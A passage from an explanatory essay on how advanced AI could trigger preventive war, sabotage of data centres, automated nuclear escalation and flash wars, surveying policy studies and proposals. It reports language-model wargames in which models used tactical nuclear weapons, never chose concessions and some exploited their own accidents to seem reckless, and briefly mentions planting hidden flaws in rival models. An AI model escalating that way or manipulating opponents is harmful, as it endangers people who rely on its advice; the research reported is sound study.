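Fearon replies that even this would not let the leader safely invade a state with well-protected nuclear weapons, so governments have less reason to take extreme measures to prevent it. Espionage could also keep the gap small, though a state that stole a model would still need enough chips to run it. These objections make a decisive lead less likely, but a government that expects its nuclear weapons to protect it from the United States might still have a motive for sabotage if it fears an American AI that nobody controls.

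China can probably follow American progress closely. Large data centres are visible from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues think one undisclosed flaw in a phone or a workplace messaging app is enough to spy on most AI companies. Delaney expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to take months or years, which would give China time to react.

States can more easily learn what a rival has built than predict what it will lead to. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. They think an attack would be most likely if the leader's AI were visibly improving itself. But this evidence, though the most convincing, might come only once the leader was strong enough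 to defend its project.

Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on inspection as well as spying. They suggest that an AI inspector could examine a data centre's code on site and report only whether anyone was training a forbidden model there. They call the idea speculative. It would also require both governments to trust the inspector.

### Whether sabotage would work

Data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no defence can currently stop a hypersonic missile from hitting an above-ground data centre. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

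The American AI industry is spread across several companies and many data centres, and Mueller thinks that crippling it with missiles would take much more than a few low-casualty strikes. Developers could also spread the training of one model across several sites. Destroying a data centre would not destroy the knowledge of how to build the model, or copies stored elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to the Stuxnet worm, but Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged and went on enriching uranium.

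MAIM's defenders can reply that most computing power is still concentrated in large sites and that moving it would take time. An attacker might also succeed without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the American armed forces unable to trust the models.

Sabotage probably works best as a way to delay a rival. Delaney counts it as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. One estimate puts the American lead at about seven months. A six-month delay would nearly erase that lead, provided that retaliation did not slow China's own programme, but it would matter much less against a lead of several years. Sabotage is therefore most useful early, when it is hardest to show that the lead is dangerous.

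### Whether attacking would look cheaper than waiting

The condition for preventive war can be used to calculate how strongly a rival would have to believe in the danger before attacking. Suppose the state leading in AI would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today. The rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI lead will make that state certain to win from next year on, and an 80 per cent chance that it will change nothing. The leading state's expected chance of winning next year is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.9, this rise from 50 to 60 per cent makes attacking worthwhile, as before, if war costs the rival less than 4 years' worth of the disputed prize.

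Using the average assumes that neither side will know next year whether the lead is decisive. If the rival will know by then, waiting becomes more attractive, because it can give in without a fight if the lead is decisive and keep its old bargaining position if not. With a war cost of c years' worth of the prize, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × (5 − c) and attacking is worth 5 − c. The highest war cost at which the rival would still attack falls from 4 years' worth to about 1.4.

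| Chance that the lead is decisive | Highest cost if the rival is still unsure next year | Highest cost if it knows by next year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | never attacks | never attacks |
| 20% | 4 years' worth | 1.4 years' worth |
| 50% | 4 years' worth | 3.2 years' worth |
| 100% | 4 years' worth | 4 years' worth |

A fairly modest belief that the lead is decisive can therefore justify an attack in which the rival would lose little. Even certainty would not justify a war in which it would lose more than the whole prize is worth, as it almost certainly would in a nuclear war. Many real attacks would do the attacker little direct harm but could escalate. If the rival would lose the equivalent of 50 years of the prize in a nuclear war, an attack with no other losses makes sense only if its chance of causing one is below 8 per cent. If the rival will soon know whether the lead is decisive, the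 limit is just under 3 per cent.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of attacking, because the model assumes that a war settles the dispute for good, whereas sabotage may have to be repeated every few months. The state that is behind may also gain by waiting. Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans do the pioneering work, copy the results and hope to put them to better use.

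But governments do not always avoid large risks. Although Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over research that looks harmless, they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

The leader also has to know what would provoke an attack. AI has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch, so the United States could add computing power a little at a time without ever giving China a clear reason to act. One reply is that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which flights into NATO airspace would get its aircraft shot down, but Delaney thinks Russia would be bolder if it knew that NATO would never fire. China could also start with minor attacks to show that it was serious.

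This reply conflicts with one of MAIM's supposed advantages. Covert sabotage is less likely to cause a war because the victim may mistake it for a fault, but then it can't serve as a warning. If China made clear that it was responsible, the warning would be stronger, but so would the pressure on Washington to retaliate.

### How likely an attack is

Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument, assuming that the United States is the leader:

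- There is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose its government or its great-power status if only the United States had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or strikes.
- If it did, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these estimates gives a probability of about 25 per cent for the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues predict. The same estimates imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Both results depend heavily on personal judgement. Lowering each estimate by 10 percentage points would reduce the 25 per cent to 15, and raising each by 10 points would increase it to 39. The events also affect one another, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected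 the United States to retaliate.

Researchers at RAND are less worried about war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash list factors that make preventive war more or less likely and apply them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. This finding is compatible with Delaney's estimate, which includes cyberattacks that might not lead to war.

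The RAND study also finds that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. That fits the logic of preventive war, since a state with a temporary monopoly expects its advantage to shrink. It would also know what AGI could do and might have better weapons, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which is a reason for caution about this finding.

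The newsletter Import AI draws a dilemma from the study. Leaders who believe in powerful AI have more reason to attack, so explaining the technology to them could increase the danger, but leaving them ignorant also seems reckless. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces, but he admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to exaggerate and are louder than the government.

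### Whether a faster race would be safer

In her chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection, Sarah Kreps argues for faster progress because she sees the uncertain years before AGI arrives as dangerous. She compares them with the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Governments would have to be able to follow the progress through published test results and each project's use of computing power and electricity.

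Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. That would be too fast for states to learn gradually, as they did during the Cold War. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces might strike on incomplete information.

Brundage also argues that competition makes developers skimp on safety. Companies used to hold back finished models for many months in some cases, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks to test them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wrote in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

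The two also expect very different timetables. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so speeding it up could remove many dangerous years. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On that forecast, speeding up AGI could shorten the wait only a little.

Racing to shorten the dangerous period reduces the total risk of attack only if it does not raise the annual risk too much. If the risk is 1 per cent a year for 20 years, the total is about 18 per cent. Cutting the period to five years reduces that total only if the annual risk stays below about 3.9 per cent.

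A race would probably make rivals more secretive, which would undermine the openness that Kreps's argument depends on. Rendall and colleagues warn that it would also leave less time and money for keeping advanced AI under control, and might provoke a competitor that is not yet racing. In their view, China's behavior does not clearly show that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has not consistently raced either, since it has allowed Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, to sell some powerful chips to China.

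Supporters of racing often see AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that this treats the other side's choice as fixed, when one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. They also count preventive war among the risks that even the probable winner would face. Kreps is probably right that uncertainty is dangerous, but her reasoning supports openness better than speed, because slower progress that everyone could see would also reduce uncertainty.

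### Taiwan's chip factories

China could slow American AI without attacking American soil by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan. Factories there, most of them owned by the company TSMC, make much of the world's supply of advanced AI chips. China claims the island for reasons unrelated to AI, but Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

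Stopping chip production would not disable the chips already in American data centres. If the United States had expected to double its computing power in a year, losing all new chips would keep it at its current level, half of what it had planned. China would lose chips as well, unless it could make its own or export controls had already cut off its supply. Looser American export controls therefore give China a larger stake in keeping the factories running, although they also help it catch up.

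Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan. In the long run this would make the island less valuable as a target, but it could also weaken the American motive to defend it. While the new factories were being built, Beijing might see a shrinking opportunity to cut off the American chip supply, which is a motive for preventive war.

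A war over Taiwan could also spread to AI facilities elsewhere. Mueller points out that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions, even if AI had not caused the war. Delaney adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun.

### Promises a rival could believe

The leader could promise not to use its advantage against its rivals, but it would face the same commitment problem as any rising power. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI both to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. The United States might not want to restrict itself this way, and the promise would reassure China only if China believed that no unrestricted copy existed.

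Some assurances are easier to give. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing AI safety research for similar reasons. Sharing it could ease fears that a rival will lose control of its AI, but not fears of what the rival will do if it keeps control.

Other proposals aim to make attacks less rewarding. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* would replace MAIM's threats with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry. Greater resilience conflicts with the advice to leave data centres exposed, and Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot get the full benefit of both protection and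 vulnerability. He adds that vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival could do enough damage to deter misbehaviour, which would be difficult against an industry as large as America's.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes giving each AI chip an extra processor in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove which computations the chip had run and, in some versions, block any that broke an agreed rule.

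Such chips could support a balance-of-power guarantee, under which no state gets far ahead. States might limit the size of their models, share access to the best ones or give each other a veto over the largest training runs. A veto would let a trailing state slow the leader without attacking. Aarne and Petrie compare the veto to a less explosive version of MAIM.

A leading state would probably prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which would let it pull ahead as long as it did not develop ways to defeat other states' nuclear deterrents. Such a guarantee is much harder to verify. A ban on large missile defences has a precedent in the ABM Treaty, but AI might invent threats that nobody had thought to ban. Detecting those could require monitoring a country's entire research system.

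Either guarantee would depend on all sides trusting the hardware. Governments have reason to doubt it, since many experts suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Rivals could design the processor together and make each other justify every choice, or each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would stop working if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also have to watch the factories, and states would need a register of advanced chips so that nobody could secretly train a model on chips without the extra processor.

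Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000 very thoroughly. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. If they had tampered with 100, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Such testing is therefore more useful against large-scale cheating, such as secretly training a new model, than against theft, because a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a finished model.

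A state that is falling behind has the most bargaining power early, before the gap in wealth and weapons grows. Its best chance to demand a guarantee may therefore come before anyone has built hardware that both sides trust.

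## Automation, speed and wars that nobody intends

AI could contribute to a war that no government chose, by misleading leaders, rushing them or acting before they can. The best-known fear is that a computer will launch nuclear weapons by itself, but there is also a risk that people will make every launch decision and base one on a machine's mistake.

### Where AI can enter a nuclear crisis

| Place | What AI might do | Main danger |
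|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Recognise missile launches in satellite and radar data | A convincing false alarm, or a missed attack |
| Intelligence summaries | Sort images and intercepted messages, draft reports | An error that leaders do not know came from a machine |
| Advice to leaders | Predict a rival's reaction, compare options | Advice that favours escalation, or that leaders trust too much |
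| Conventional weapons near nuclear forces | Steer drones, choose targets, speed up operations | An unintended attack on nuclear weapons or their command links |
| Launch | Fire weapons, or hand over the authority to fire, when set conditions are met | A nuclear attack caused by a fault |

Intelligence summaries are probably the easiest way for AI to influence nuclear decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state meant to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered it all but certain that AI would enter the systems around them. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports of enemy troop movements, and an error in the summary could pass through several documents before reaching a president who did not know AI was involved. Shanahan wants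 officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

Developments since then fit his concern. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The Pentagon is concentrating on office work, planning and intelligence analysis, and it used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in its recent operations in Iran. China's priorities look similar. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions, though the most secret projects might not appear in such documents.

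AI-generated content from outside a government can also mislead its leaders. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

AI's effect on decision time is less clear. AI helps hypersonic weapons steer around sensors, which AI Frontiers estimates could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. But software that recognised a launch sooner would restore some of that time.

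### Automation bias and simulated attacks

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement or other evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) cites an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to point out, and they followed its bad advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft partly because they trusted their system's identification of targets.

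This bias is especially dangerous in nuclear warning because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system examines 2,000 suspicious events a year and wrongly reports an attack for one in every 10,000. It will raise a false alarm about once every five years. If the chance of a real attack is 1 per cent a year and the system would never miss one, about 95 per cent of its alarms will be false, even though the officer on duty will know it as a system that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

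An AI warning system also has to learn what an attack looks like, and nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack. Engineers have real data on harmless events, such as space launches and sunlight on clouds, but they have to simulate attacks. The simulations reflect their designers' guesses about how an enemy would behave. A system trained on them might miss a different kind of attack, or mistake an unfamiliar harmless event for an attack. Testing it on more simulations from the same designers would not reveal the problem. An officer whose software had been right for years might also be slower than Petrov was to reject a false alarm.

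### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to automating nuclear launch, with the Perimeter system, or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, explain that someone first had to switch it on. It then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions, using sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. It passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker only if it detected an explosion and found no working link to the leadership.

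Specialists disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most of the accounts that Horowitz summarises, the system gave authority to local commanders and launched rockets that transmitted the order to attack, so an officer in a bunker could still refuse. If the system launched the rockets by itself, missile crews would have received an order that no living person had given.

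Perimeter required both an explosion and a broken communications link, which protected against many simple faults, but a single bomb in Moscow, whoever set it off, could have produced both signals. The system also gave leaders who trusted it less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, since they knew that retaliation would follow even if they died.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need a similar system based on AI, because new missiles leave too little time to respond. Their case is weaker for a country whose submarines can retaliate days after an attack, if an order can still reach them.

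### Which states will take the risk

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to automate in dangerous ways. A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons in the first minutes of an attack has more use for a machine that reacts at once, because slower procedures with people in charge might take too long. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States.

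The Soviet case fits this argument only if confidence includes confidence that leaders will be able to give the order. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it developed Perimeter, but it feared an attack on its leaders. AI could therefore also encourage states to automate their response if it makes submarines easier to find or command links easier to cut.

The type of government may matter too. Horowitz thinks autocrats could embrace AI because they distrust their own officers, and automation would leave fewer people between the ruler and the weapons. AI Frontiers predicts the opposite, because autocrats dislike giving up decisions. Both could be right, since a ruler might automate how his orders are carried out while still deciding himself when to give them.

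Horowitz also describes how trust in a technology can change over time. At first people expect too much of it, and this is when automation bias does most harm. After disappointments they trust it too little, even though it is improving. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loading ones were available. With experience, people's trust comes to match how well the technology performs. Officers could believe a false alarm because they trust software too much, or ignore software that would have exposed one because they trust it too little.

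Horowitz acknowledges that not every technology follows this path. Nuclear warning may never reach the last stage. In peacetime, officers learn how a system handles harmless events, but not how it would handle an attack. Developers also replace AI models often, so officers may have to start again with each new version.

### Threats with a computer behind them

Perimeter was a means of retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz warned in August 2026 that a state could also use automation to support conquest, by threatening a nuclear attack on anyone who defended the victim. The prospect of retaliation would not deter a computer unless someone programmed it to take that into account, so letting it decide whether to launch could make the threat more believable.

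The evidence comes from three British surveys about a Russian invasion of Estonia: one of 800 citizens in 2023, one of about 1,060 citizens in 2024, and one of 117 members of parliament in October 2024. In the first, some respondents were told that a computer, not President Putin, would make the final decision. Automation made citizens in that survey more likely to believe the threat and more willing to back down. The second survey left out that sentence. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

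Whether Russia's nuclear threat was explicit mattered more to members of parliament than whether it was automated. On average, they put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at 34.3 per cent after a vague warning, 38.5 per cent after an explicit threat that Putin would carry out himself, and 39.1 per cent after an automated one. Automation still made them somewhat more willing to back down. The August article reports that automated threats were more credible but does not mention how small this effect was among the politicians.

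Survey respondents were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. A real government would struggle to confirm this, and its rival could secretly keep a way to override the computer. Automation makes a leader's commitment convincing only if the other side can check the software, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow. A state might still gain something from the uncertainty, since the machine would be another threat that leaves something to chance.

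### Flash war

In a flash war, automated systems on two sides would react to each other so fast that the fighting would escalate before people could stop it. People usually compare it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by about a trillion dollars within minutes.

This kind of spiral happens when each side responds to an attack with a stronger one. Speed alone does not cause it, but speed removes the chance for people to notice the spiral and change the rule for responding. Suppose each side's drones respond to every attack with one that is 10 per cent stronger. The attacks double in strength after about seven exchanges, which takes seven hours at one exchange an hour and seven seconds at one a second. If each side instead responds with an attack that is 10 per cent weaker, the fighting dies down at either speed.

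The comparison with the stock market is weak in several ways, some of which make the military danger greater and others smaller. Share prices recovered most of their losses the same day. A five-second pause in trading on one futures exchange helped end the fall, and stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. No authority can pause two armed forces or cancel an attack. Trading firms' programs also interact every day, whereas rival armed forces keep theirs secret. AI Frontiers predicts that military AI systems will first interact in a live crisis.

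Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading firms let computers buy and sell without human approval, but no government is known to let a computer launch nuclear weapons that way. Ships and aircraft also need time to move, and they run out of ammunition. The most plausible flash war is therefore a rapid clash between drones or cyber weapons, after which leaders have to decide whether it was deliberate.

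### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have let language models play the leaders in such a crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the governments of eight fictional countries. All five escalated, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. Companies have since replaced all of those models.

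In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, 21 games in all. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then secretly chose its move from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose move was replaced could tell that this was an accident.

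Counting both sides of its game against itself, each model had 14 roles:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% (12 roles) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% (11 roles) | 7% (1 role, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% (9 roles) | 14% (2 roles, both through accidents) |

In 95 per cent of games, both sides made nuclear threats or put their forces on alert. Neither step involves using a weapon, but news reports often said that the models chose nuclear war in 95 per cent of games. After one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other reduced its aggression only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

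GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most under deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six roles it played without a deadline, and in all eight of the roles it played with one. A difference this large would very rarely arise by chance, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot be sure that the time limit was the cause. If it was, a model that passes a safety test without a deadline could still behave dangerously under time pressure.

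AI Frontiers argues that these games are weak evidence about real governments, because they rest on the assumption that a leader would let a model decide or would follow its advice blindly. Political leaders are confident in their own judgement and very unlikely to give up the most important decision of their lives. The models also have the information that losing ends the game, and nobody dies if they are wrong.

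The objection is convincing for launch decisions but weaker for advice, which a leader can follow in part or without knowing that a model helped to write it. Payne's games do not test that, since no person received the advice. A better experiment would give officials recommendations from a model and measure how often they noticed that it never suggested a concession. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in 2026, has extended the testing of models to proliferation and arms control.

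### How smaller wars could draw in great powers

An unintended great-power war could also begin as someone else's war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe three ways this could happen as AI advances:

- Great powers back opposite sides and get drawn in. A Chinese clash with Philippine ships near Second Thomas Shoal, for example, could trigger the American promise to defend the Philippines.
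- Smaller wars damage relations between great powers. AI-generated disinformation makes it harder for them to establish what happened.
- Smaller wars serve as testing grounds for AI weapons, and the results speed up an arms race. One Ukrainian system already picks out about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage.

For the first route, in which a smaller war escalates into one between great powers, the risk can be estimated by multiplying four quantities: the number of smaller wars, the share in which great powers back opposite sides, the chance that this involvement escalates, and the chance that efforts to calm the situation fail. If governments defuse 99 per cent of dangerous escalations, and AI lowers that to 95 per cent, the chance of failure rises from 1 to 5 per cent, and the risk of war rises fivefold even if nothing else changes.

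The strongest evidence against Kempkey and colleagues is the Cold War, when dozens of smaller wars took place and, by their count, none became a war between great powers. They reply that the danger was high but governments managed it. Rivals had hours to decide, direct lines to each other and some distance from the forces they supported, and AI could weaken all three safeguards. Some of their evidence for the danger, such as the 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems from 1977 to 1984, concerns the nuclear standoff in general, not smaller wars.

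The count of zero is also less reassuring than it looks. If each of 50 such wars had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a great-power war, the chance that none did would still be about 61 per cent. And the count leaves out the Korean War, which began between two Korean governments and arguably became a great-power war.

Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that AI will raise the risk than about how much, and they say the increase may be small. Supporting one side in secret can help a great power avoid a direct clash, and AI could improve warning and communication in a crisis. Drones have also caused very heavy losses in large armoured attacks in Ukraine, and if AI weapons continue to favour defence, testing them in small wars may not make a large one more likely.

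### Pledges of human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a non-binding agreement that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep human control over nuclear decisions, without mentioning AI. The Federation of American Scientists notes that an American law for the 2025 financial year also says AI should not weaken the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's nuclear order.

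Progress has been modest since then. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp called the Chinese commitment a valuable first step but said much work remained. Horowitz's list of states that have made such a commitment does not include Russia. The failed Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May also cut human control from its draft.

According to AI Frontiers, Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would have considered letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The pledge covers only the last row of the table of places where AI can enter a crisis. A president could keep it and still order an attack because an AI warning system gave a false alarm. The pledge would also be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot tell what software can do by looking at the missile or bunker that runs it.

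Horowitz proposes a separate agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. He would model it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the American and Soviet navies shared information to avoid misunderstandings. States would tell each other about autonomous systems they had deployed, making a rival less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. He thinks the naval agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only slightly and that the new one would work best in peacetime.

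The accidents in Payne's games show why such an agreement could help and how states might abuse it. An accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate attack. But some models tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that an opponent who thought them reckless might give way. A government could also call a deliberate attack a malfunction. Its rival would have more reason to believe the excuse if the rival had known about the system beforehand and the same fault had not already happened several times.
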